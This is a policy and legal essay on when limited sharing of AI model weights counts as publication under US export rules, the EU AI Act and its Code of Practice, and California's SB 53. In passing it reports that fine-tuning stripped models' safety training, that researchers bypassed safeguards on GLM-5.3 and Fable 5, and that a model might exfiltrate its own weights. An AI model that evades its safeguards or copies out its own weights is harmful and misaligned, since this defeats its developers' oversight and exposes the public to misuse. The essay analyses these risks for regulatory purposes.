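# When limited sharing of model weights should count as public disclosure

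## Model weights, copies and the question of when sharing becomes publication

Model weights are the learned numbers inside an AI model. Together with the model's architecture, which specifies how those numbers act on an input, they determine the model's output. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers, give copies to a few partners or approved researchers, or post them for anyone to download. A copy can also leak. Lawmakers and regulators attach consequences to weights that are "published", "publicly available" or "widely available". These terms work well enough for weights that are kept private or posted for anyone, but poorly for weights shared with a limited group. A developer that sends its weights to a dozen universities under licence has not published them in the ordinary sense, yet a dozen institutions outside its control now have a working model. The question is when the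 rules should treat such sharing as if the weights were public.

### What a holder can do

A set of weights is a computer file whose size is the number of weights times the bytes used to store each one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, so it occupies about 810 gigabytes at its original precision of two bytes per weight, or 405 gigabytes at one byte. Either version fits on an ordinary external disk, but running the model takes much more hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum at eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers, though it notes that renting machines from a cloud provider is often easier. Smaller models run on a personal computer.

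Anyone with a working copy of the weights, lawful or not, is a holder. A holder can run the model without an account with the developer, a connection to its servers, or a permission check in the software. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, pointed out in a 2024 report on open weights that this independence is useful because a hospital or a bank can run a model without sending its data to anyone. This independence also means that the developer does not see what the holder does.

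Holders can change the model too. Fine-tuning, which means briefly continuing the training on new examples, costs far less than training a model from scratch. Developers use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and a holder can use it to remove those refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) surveys experiments on this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another team needed roughly a hundred examples to break the safeguards.

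With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The user sends requests through a website or a programming interface (an API) and receives only the model's output. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the developer can still detect and disrupt misuse, ban users, repair safeguards as people find holes in them, and withdraw the model altogether. Hosting does not guarantee safety. Zhan and colleagues, whose work the *MAIAM* survey also covers, stripped the protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service. But a developer can shut such a service down within hours.

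No comparable step exists for a copy. A developer can ask a distribution platform such as Hugging Face to remove the file, which stops new downloads from that page, but people who already have the file can pass it on by other means. Some developers choose channels that don't allow even this kind of removal. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another and no single party can stop them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) also observes that a developer cannot make holders install a corrected version, and that a holder who wants to exploit a flaw has good reason to keep the old one.

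*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on testing models against European guidelines on anonymous data, counts weights among the releases that nobody can withdraw, whether the developer published them openly or shared them with a known partner. It adds that the two cases call for assessment from different perspectives. Weights are as impossible to withdraw from one recipient as from a million, but the legal judgement perhaps should not be the same. A developer with one known partner knows whom to ask for deletion and may have a contract to enforce, but it must rely on the partner's word because it has no technical means of checking that every copy is gone.

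### Between staged access and open download

The usual framework for classifying model releases comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Irene Solaiman, then at the AI platform company Hugging Face, sorted releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels, from closed to open.

| Level | What outsiders receive | Do outsiders hold the weights? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | No | DeepMind's Gopher |
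| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | Depends on the stage | OpenAI's GPT-2 at its first release |
| Hosted | A website or chat interface | No | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A programming interface, sometimes with fine-tuning | No | OpenAI's GPT-3 at its first release |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components | Yes | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | Yes | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

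For the question of publication, the third column matters more than the order of the rows. It shows one sharp break, between API access and download. The entry for staged release varies because staging describes only the timing of a release. A developer can begin with a hosted model and end with a download, or begin by sending the weights to ten laboratories, and both count as staged. In Solaiman's scheme, gating, the practice of admitting only selected people, is a further choice that a developer can make about hosted, API or downloadable access, rather than a level of its own. "Downloadable" therefore covers both a file sent to a few vetted academics and a file that anyone can download.

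The hard cases fall between staged access and open download, where the weights have left the developer's hands but only some people are supposed to have them. Solaiman considered gating an unreliable technical barrier for downloads, because researchers share things within their circles and the developer cannot fully monitor whether an approved user has sent the file to someone else. She still thought it had some use as an obstacle. Her example of staging shows how weak that obstacle can be. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion first as a hosted model, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days into the hosted stage. Meta's LLaMA, which the company meant for approved researchers, leaked the following year.

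Developers and their advisers have still kept the middle options. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places gated and researcher-only access between a closed API and fully open weights, and favours staged release because developers and defenders can watch uptake at each step. How much they can learn depends on how long each step lasts. Solaiman estimated that serious research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. When the Chinese company Z.ai found in August 2026 that its GLM-5.3 model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, it delayed the public release of the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

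### What "widely available" leaves open

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required a public consultation and a report on powerful general-purpose models whose weights are "widely available". NTIA was responsible for both. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) NTIA's 2024 request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, described "openness" and "wide availability" as "terms without clear definition or consensus". It gave public posting online as an example of wide availability and asked the public how to treat more limited sharing, including whether weights should count as widely available once they reach a certain number of recipients, such as 10,000 entities.

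GitHub, the code-hosting company, challenged the easy example too, arguing in its response that wide availability depends on discovery. Most of what people post on the internet stays obscure, so a file that anyone can access can remain almost unknown until a large platform spreads it.

Part of the trouble is that people use one phrase for three separate questions.

- **Availability in fact.** Can a member of the public who wants the weights get them? The evidence is practical: working links, torrents, search results, an approval form that turns people away or one that never does. The developer's wishes are beside the point.
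- **Authorisation.** Did the developer permit general distribution? The evidence here is in licences, agreements and announcements.
- **Legal duty.** What should the law require or excuse as a result, and of whom?

Whether a developer has authorised public access and whether the public can actually get the weights are often different matters. After the Stable Diffusion leak, the public could get weights that Stability AI had not yet released. A developer that posts a file on an obscure server has authorised everyone to download it but, if GitHub is right, has reached hardly anyone. If a developer gates a download but approves every applicant, the weights are open in practice despite the formal restriction.

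Neither factual answer settles the legal question. A rule might exempt published technology from export licensing. If a leak counted as publication under that rule, a thief could remove the licensing requirement for everyone. Another rule might require a developer to warn the authorities once a dangerous model is in public hands. Ignoring a leak because the developer never agreed to it would defeat the purpose of that rule. The same leak can therefore sensibly count as publication under the second rule but not the first. Although both kinds of rule use the word "public", it is a mistake to look for a single definition before asking what legal consequences depend on it.

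Solaiman and colleagues distinguish weights that are available from weights that are accessible, meaning that people have the machines, money and skill to use them. If a model needs $200,000 of chips, posting its weights makes them available to everyone but accessible to few. This distinction helps in estimating harm, but it is a poor reason to call posted weights unpublished, because people can rent the hardware and the barrier does not last. According to *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, models that fit on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

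Patent lawyers use "accessible" differently, to mean that people could have found the thing, and their usage is more promising here. Because an inventor cannot patent what the public already had, courts have long had to decide whether a document that only a few people saw had become public. Under the American test, roughly, it had if interested and skilled people could have located it with reasonable diligence. That is close to the question of availability in fact, and judges have developed the test through the awkward middle cases that AI rules mostly don't address. The fit is imperfect because patent courts are concerned with whether an idea had reached the public. A reader can get an idea by understanding a document, but getting a model requires getting the file, and from then on the worry is what people do with it.

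### How far open models trail closed ones

All this matters more because the models that anyone can download are capable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. The leading closed model scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

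Other measures give somewhat longer lags, especially for hacking, the ability that has worried governments most this year. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag across many benchmarks at four months. In July, AISI found leading open models 4 to 7 months behind on its cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The two teams used different tests and models, so the October estimate does not show that the gap has widened since July.

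Limiting access to a model can give defenders a useful head start, even if it lasts only a few months. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own, to a limited group of defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) described GLM-5.3 as an open model with similarly strong abilities. Using simple techniques, they got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI also found that the model turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

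The gap roughly limits what a leak of a current public model adds, because open models of about the same strength will probably follow within months. NTIA similarly recommended judging the risk of open weights by what they add to models already in circulation. This limit does not apply to unreleased models. Raschka compares only publicly available models and warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so a partner that receives the weights of an unreleased model may have a model well over 93 days ahead of anything the public can download.

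## "Published" in US export control law

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence before a company sends goods, software or "technology" (roughly, the information needed to develop, produce or use something) abroad. Section 734.7 excludes published software and technology from the regulations. A developer therefore needs no export licence to post its weights for anyone to download, but may need one to send the same file to a single foreign laboratory.

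### Two conditions and five routes

The current text of *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR treats unclassified technology or software as published if it "has been made available to the public" without "restrictions upon its further dissemination". "Unclassified" refers to the government's secrecy system, so material that a company marks "confidential" can still be unclassified. A download open to everyone can fail to count as published because its terms forbid redistribution. Sending a file to one friend, even without restrictions, is also not enough, because the public cannot get it.

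The section then lists five routes to publication:

- subscriptions open without restriction to any individual who wants to obtain or buy the material;
- libraries and other collections open to the public;
- unlimited distribution at a conference, trade show or similar event that the interested public can generally attend;
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on websites available to the public;
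- submission of a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or other "representation of knowledge" to co-authors, editors, reviewers, conference organisers or certain researchers, with the intention that it will become public if accepted.

The words "such as" introduce the list, so other routes could also qualify. Material can be sold or copyrighted and still count as published; otherwise, hardly any book in a shop would qualify. When BIS rewrote the section, it explained in the Federal Register's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that the relevant restrictions do not include copyright or ordinary property rights in the physical medium.

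An internet post also needs no audience to count as publication. One commenter on the 2016 rule called internet posting a "loophole", because the site might be obscure and the regulation sets no minimum time online. BIS replied that whatever meets the definition is outside the EAR. So a developer could perhaps publish a model by posting it for an afternoon on a public page that nobody knew about. The rule would give little support to GitHub's argument that a file hardly anyone can find is hardly available.

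Publication has a stronger effect than a licence exception. An exception usually comes with conditions on the destination, the recipient or the records that an exporter keeps. Published technology is not "subject to the EAR" at all, so the exporter need not check the destination or recipient. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay in the Harvard Law Review, the exemption reflects First Amendment values of free access to information, as does a similar exemption in American sanctions law. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) also gives a practical reason, which is that developers lose control of weights once they are published.

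Exporting unpublished weights does not always require a licence. Technology that is subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List, the government's list of sensitive items, is classed as EAR99, and most EAR99 exports do not need a licence. BIS can still require one for particular users or uses, as it did for one company in June 2026. It cannot use the EAR to do this for technology that the regulations do not cover.

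### Licences, gates and transfers to researchers

If a developer posts weights for anyone to download under a research-only licence, the limit on use should not prevent them from counting as published, because the definition concerns dissemination and not what people do with the material. A clause that forbids recipients to pass the file on is more likely to disqualify the weights, because it directly restricts further dissemination. One could argue that the clause merely restates the developer's copyright, which BIS disregards, but copyright binds everyone by general law, whereas the clause is a promise that the developer obtained from each recipient. A cautious exporter would treat those weights as unpublished. If the developer also chooses the recipients, as Meta meant to do with LLaMA, the weights fail both conditions.

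The subscription route is the nearest comparison for a gated download. A form that admits everyone who fills it in looks like a subscription, even if it asks for a name and a fee. If a reviewer turns some applicants away, the comparison fails because the material is no longer available to "any individual" who wants it. A developer that blocks downloads from sanctioned countries out of caution may therefore lose the exemption that would have made the block unnecessary. A reviewer who approves every applicant is a closer case. The phrase "has been made available" refers to what actually happened, which favours the developer, but the developer would need the approval records to prove that no one was turned away.

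The manuscript route treats material as published even while only an editor or a co-author has it. A developer might be able to use it to send weights to a dozen universities, since in 2016 BIS added "researchers conducting fundamental research" to the permitted recipients. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. Weights might qualify as a "representation of knowledge", since the list of eligible material already includes algorithms and computer-readable datasets.

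The real obstacle is the intention to publish, because the sender must intend to make the weights themselves public, not just a paper about the model. The neighbouring exemption for fundamental research does not cover controlled technology or software that someone releases in order to conduct the research, according to a note BIS attached to that section. It therefore does not cover weights that a university receives as a tool for its experiments. Under the older text, material that a company sponsor initially gave to university researchers also stayed subject to the EAR if the parties agreed that the sponsor could withhold it from publication.

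A developer has a better case if it gives researchers an early copy and firmly plans to post the weights two weeks later. The wording still fits badly, because the provision covers material that will become public "if accepted for publication or presentation", and no editor has to accept weights that a developer posts itself.

### When someone else posts the file

Under a literal reading of section 734.7, a thief could end the licensing requirement by posting a stolen copy. The phrase "has been made available" does not specify who must make the information available, and posting on a public website is one of the listed ways to do so. A commenter pointed out in 2016 that the definition did not seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and added only that other laws and regulations address such cases.

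That answer supports two readings. Posting a stolen file may publish it, leaving the owner to rely on theft, trade secret or copyright law. Or the definition may assume that the owner decides to publish, in which case a stolen file stays controlled wherever it appears. BIS did not choose between these readings in the Federal Register notice, and the text in force in August 2026 still does not specify who must do the posting.

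Liability for the theft is clearer. Under section 734.15(b), anyone who uses a password or a hack to "release" controlled technology to himself or someone else needs the same authorisation as for exporting it to that person. BIS explained that the hacker is responsible, even if he did not know the data were controlled, and that an unwitting victim is not. The victim becomes liable only in special circumstances, such as conspiring with the thief. So if the weights needed a licence, a thief who sends them abroad without one breaks the rules, and posting them later does not undo the violation.

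The law is unclear about people who download the file afterwards. The literal reading seems more workable for them, because a stranger looking at a public page often can't tell whether the person who posted the file had permission. But under that reading, a crime would end a control that BIS had thought necessary.

### Published files that stay controlled

Lawmakers could avoid that drawback by adding an exception to section 734.7, which already contains some. Paragraph (b) keeps most published encryption software under the EAR. Encryption source code is subject to the regulations in electronic form but not in a printed book.

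Paragraph (c) deals with gun files. It keeps software or technology under control when all of the following hold:

- it is for producing a firearm, or a frame or receiver, in one of four listed classes;
- someone has made it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format, such as AMF, which 3D printers use, or G-code, which drives machine tools;
- it is ready to go into a machine that will make the frame, the receiver or the complete firearm.

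The paragraph therefore applies to the same act that makes other technology "published." BIS adopted it in January 2020, but a court injunction that March blocked the transfer of control over certain files from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce. After a court vacated the injunction, the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) announced the transfer. The Trump administration reversed much of a Biden-era firearms rule in September 2025 but kept the new classes that the paragraph now refers to, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Reverses Biden-Era Firearms Export Control Rule* (2025).

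Weights, like a gun file, are useful mainly because a machine can run them, and the person who loads them need not understand them. A similar paragraph could keep weights above some level of capability under the EAR even after posting. That would largely settle the question about leaks, since a person who reposted a stolen copy would be dealing in a controlled item whether or not the first posting had "published" it. It would also turn every open release of such a model into an export that might need a licence, and it would not retrieve copies already in circulation. BIS did almost the opposite when it wrote a control for weights.

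### The 2025 control on closed weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a new entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The E marks the entry as technology; software entries have a D. BIS reasoned that sending advanced models abroad raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when they go to a trustworthy recipient in an allied country. It also noted that trained weights are the valuable part of a model, because others can often find the architecture in published work or reverse-engineer it.

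As the law firm Perkins Coie explains in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a total BIS used as a proxy for capability. This threshold was roughly double what the most advanced models of the time had needed, so the control applied to no existing model at first. A developer needed a licence to send a covered model's weights to any country. BIS would presume denial if the recipient or its parent company was headquartered outside a group of 19 countries that included the United States. Companies from those 19 countries could receive weights without an individual licence if they stored them in a facility that met set security standards.

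The rule did not cover open weights, however much computing had gone into training them. It treated limited sharing as an export, so a developer that wanted to share a large model with a few foreign universities had to deal with licences and security standards. The developer would have faced neither if it had released the weights to everyone.

Published models also affected which closed models the control covered. The entry left out any closed model trained with fewer operations than the minimum needed to match the most advanced open model. If matching the best open model took at least 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 was exempt even though it had passed the basic threshold. Each stronger open release could make the minimum "float upwards", as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes it. Companies could not look up the minimum, so they had to classify their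 own models with the help of BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to do it.

The control also applied to closed models built on open ones if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. Light fine-tuning of a published model therefore did not bring the private version under control.

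This design makes the unsettled question about leaks more serious. If a stolen frontier model had counted as published, export controls would no longer have applied to it, and its release could also have raised the threshold for controlling every rival's closed model. ArentFox Schiff says the comparison is with the most advanced model "that has been published", so the uncertainty over whether unauthorised posting counts as publication would also have affected 4E091.

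The question never became practical, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. Commerce had only announced the rescission, although people commonly describe the rule as rescinded. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, accepted Commerce's position that the planned rescission was not yet final, and the law firm Pillsbury's account of the decision notes that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The one list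 entry written for model weights therefore has no force in practice, though a future administration might not have to draft it again from scratch.

### The June 2026 directive and hosted access

With 4E091 dormant, Commerce used a different tool against a model whose weights had not been distributed. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two hosted versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was limited to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities.

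On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), the letter barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

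Lutnick relied on both a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technology and section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked about the legal basis and whether open-weight models with the same capability remained in unrestricted use. Published weights are outside the EAR, so Commerce could not have restricted them with the same kind of letter.

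On 26 June Commerce dropped the requirement for Mythos 5 when the recipients were listed organisations, including their foreign employees. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew it for both models in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and access returned the next day. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June and dropped its case once access was back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court ruled on the directive in that case. In July Kessler told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

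The remaining dispute is about the word "release". Under the EAR, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even though nothing crosses a border. This rule is fairly easy to apply to weights. Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), calls them the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the actual technology. But a control on weights alone would mainly affect the developer's foreign staff, since ordinary users of a hosted model never receive the weights.

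The case against treating hosted access as a release is strong. BIS wrote in 2016 that a release happens only when technology or software is actually revealed, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. A user who sends a prompt sees the answer but not the weights or the code. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the cloud industry has relied on for the view that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

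Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on a large number of its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version that a computer runs, but the EAR do not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation also produces an imitation of the model without transferring the original weights.

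A more promising argument for control is that a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. If a model writes code for a missile guidance system, to use Just Security's example, the user has certainly received that code. Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition arguably covers such output. But this argument would justify control over particular outputs, and the June letter applied to the models as a whole.

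Commerce's theory is also hard to reconcile with section 734.7. Anthropic sold subscriptions to Fable 5 to the general public, and a subscription open to any individual is the first route to publication that the section lists. If a prompt and a reply release the model's technology, Anthropic had already come close to publishing it three days before the letter arrived, and published technology needs no licence. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the section a "plausible out" for the company. The argument depends on Commerce's premise that answers release the technology, because subscribers who receive answers do not receive the weights and cannot pass them on. It would not have helped with Mythos 5, which only chosen partners could use.

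## "Publicly available" and "deployed" in AI laws and voluntary codes

Most laws written for AI attach duties to supplying a model, even to a single recipient, and few depend on the word "published". Suppose an American developer trains a new frontier model and sells a copy of the weights to one German carmaker, which runs the model on its own machines and promises not to share the weights. The developer has placed the model on the market under EU law and deployed it under California law. But the weights are not publicly available in any ordinary sense, so the developer has a supplier's duties without the relief that some rules give for releasing weights to everyone.

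### Placing a model on the market

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Most of these rules begin to apply when a provider places a model on the Union market, which means making it available there for the first time. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, even at no charge.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list several ways a provider can place a model on the market, including uploading it to a public repository, offering it through an API or a chatbot, and copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure. The last example covers the German carmaker. Because hosted access also counts, a model can be on the market whether or not anyone outside the provider holds its weights.

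A transfer outside Europe can have the same effect. If a partner in Japan builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market and the original developer as its provider. The partner becomes the provider only if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way". A developer that shares weights with a few foreign companies therefore has good reason to put such an exclusion in each contract.

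Universities are a harder case, because the supply has to be part of a commercial activity. Free supply can still be commercial. A company that gives weights to a dozen laboratories to build demand for a later product is presumably acting commercially, while a non-profit institute that shares a model with its collaborators may not be. The Commission wants each case assessed individually, but its guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

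Giving outside testers access to a model probably doesn't count as placing it on the market. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, discussed below, developers of the most advanced models finish a full risk assessment, normally including tests by independent evaluators, before they place a model on the market. They couldn't have evaluators test the model first if giving them access already counted as placing it on the market.

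Once a model is on the market, its provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before putting the model on the market. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it, so this duty can arise before training ends and long before anyone else gets a copy.

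### The EU's open-source exemption

Article 53(2) of the Act is where public availability helps a developer. It lifts the two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) lifts the duty to appoint a representative, if the release meets all of these conditions:

- the licence is free and open-source, so that people may access, use, modify and redistribute the model;
- the provider does not make money from that access, use, modification or distribution;
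- the weights, information on the architecture and information on how to use the model are publicly available;
- the model does not have systemic risk.

The provider still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, because an open release does not necessarily reveal what data went into the model. The Code's transparency chapter has the same carve-out (Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*, unofficial edition).

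Limited sharing fails the first condition, access, which the European Commission understands as the right of anyone interested to obtain the model freely. A provider may verify users' identities for safety or security, but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A form that checks identity and then lets everyone through therefore meets the condition, but having a committee pick a dozen universities does not. The Commission also treats collecting personal data like charging a price unless it serves only the security of the model, so a developer whose sign-up page feeds a marketing list could lose the exemption.

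A research-only licence also disqualifies the release, however many people can download the file. The guidelines list it among the unacceptable restrictions, along with bans on redistribution, extra licensing requirements for services with many users, and separate licences for commercial purposes. The rule about user numbers excludes some of the best-known downloadable models, because Meta's Llama licences have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

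The Commission is less strict about safety restrictions, and allows providers to include terms that restrict dangerous uses if the terms are proportionate and based on objective criteria. This is hard to reconcile with another paragraph of the same guidelines, under which the licence should allow use without any restrictions beyond attribution and sharing on similar terms. A developer that wants to forbid work on biological weapons, for example, can probably rely on the paragraph about dangerous uses because it is more specific.

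Anyone can still download weights released under a research-only licence, and they would probably count as "published" under section 734.7 of the American export rules. A developer could therefore post such weights without an American export permit but still have to complete the full European paperwork. The EU gives its exemption partly because open licensing encourages research and innovation, and a licence that forbids commercial work encourages them less.

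Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU AI Act. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The main changes concern deadlines and supervisors' powers, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also points to new prohibited practices and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules. The conditions in Article 53(2) appear unchanged since the EU adopted them in 2024, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that misapply them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

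### When the duty to secure weights ends

Public availability matters in a different way for models with systemic risk. Their providers must protect them against theft, and the Code of Practice sets a date when they can stop. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, and developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. The relevant part, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

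Under the code, signatories secure a model until its weights are "publicly available for download" or securely deleted. Giving a copy to a partner meets neither condition. The code evidently treats restricted access as a period before public availability, since its examples of staged access include "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially" and limiting an API to vetted users.

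During that period the signatory must plan for threats from insiders and from outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. An appendix on "unreleased" weights adds encryption in storage and in transit, alerts when someone copies the file to an unmanaged device, decryption only into temporary memory, and a secure register of every device and location where the weights are stored.

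The register is meant to ensure accountability over "all copies", which most naturally includes copies on a partner's machines. A developer that shares weights with twelve universities would then have twelve more sites to account for, whereas posting the weights for everyone would end the duty altogether. A signatory can't publish just to avoid this work, because it must first determine that the risks of the release are acceptable. Still, the security requirements are most demanding when a developer shares weights with a small group.

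The Code also excuses a signatory from securing a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that the public can download, presumably because a thief would gain little. Open models are so close to the frontier that this exception could cover many closed models. On the index that Raschka used, it would cover every closed model that scores below Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the Code does not specify whether a model must be weaker in every respect. A closed model might be weaker than an open one overall and still be better at designing a pathogen. Signatories are supposed to interpret the Code in light of systemic risk, so it is safer to compare dangerous capabilities separately.

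Like the export rules, both provisions leave open who has to make the weights available. Read literally, they would end a developer's duty to guard its model once a thief posted the stolen weights, and would also excuse every rival whose model is weaker. This result is easier to accept here than in export control, because guarding the original protects very little once strangers can download a copy. But it would be a poor result if the stolen file had been online for only an hour and almost nobody had found it.

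A signatory to the Code must still report the loss of weights after its duty to guard them ends. The European Commission counts the exfiltration of weights as a serious incident even if no one is shown to have misused the copy. The signatory must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

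The definition of exfiltration seems written for break-ins and hacking. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the glossary, exfiltration means that the model itself or an "unauthorised actor" accesses or transfers the weights from secure storage. This applies less clearly to a researcher who received the weights lawfully and then posts them in breach of the licence. The researcher could be considered unauthorised from the moment of posting, and a cautious signatory would read it that way. The definition of insider threats, which mentions accidental leaks, helps with planning against such a case but not with reporting it.

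### Deployment in California and New York

American states have so far borrowed from the European approach to frontier models without adopting its open-source exemption. The two sets of rules are close enough that the evaluation group METR drew on both in one template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the act, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, so sharing it with one third party is enough. Hosted access is covered because it allows use, and the references to copying and modification fit a transfer of weights particularly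 well.

The definition excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Sending the weights to a security laboratory that will try to break the safeguards is therefore not deployment, while sending them to a carmaker that will use the model is. Sending them to a university could count as either, depending on whether it plans to study the model or use it to study something else. A laboratory that does both would have to decide which purpose is primary. The developer should probably state the purpose in the agreement, since the weights are the same in either case.

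Deploying a new frontier model to a single company can oblige the developer to disclose publicly that the model exists, even if the transfer is confidential and the weights stay private. By the time it deploys the model, the developer must publish a transparency report on its website, with information such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details.

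SB 53 requires large developers to describe in a published safety framework how they secure "unreleased" weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The statute does not define "unreleased". If every deployment counted as a release, a developer could leave weights it had shared with one partner out of that part of its framework. That would make little sense, because those weights are still worth stealing. It seems better to read "unreleased" as "not released to the public".

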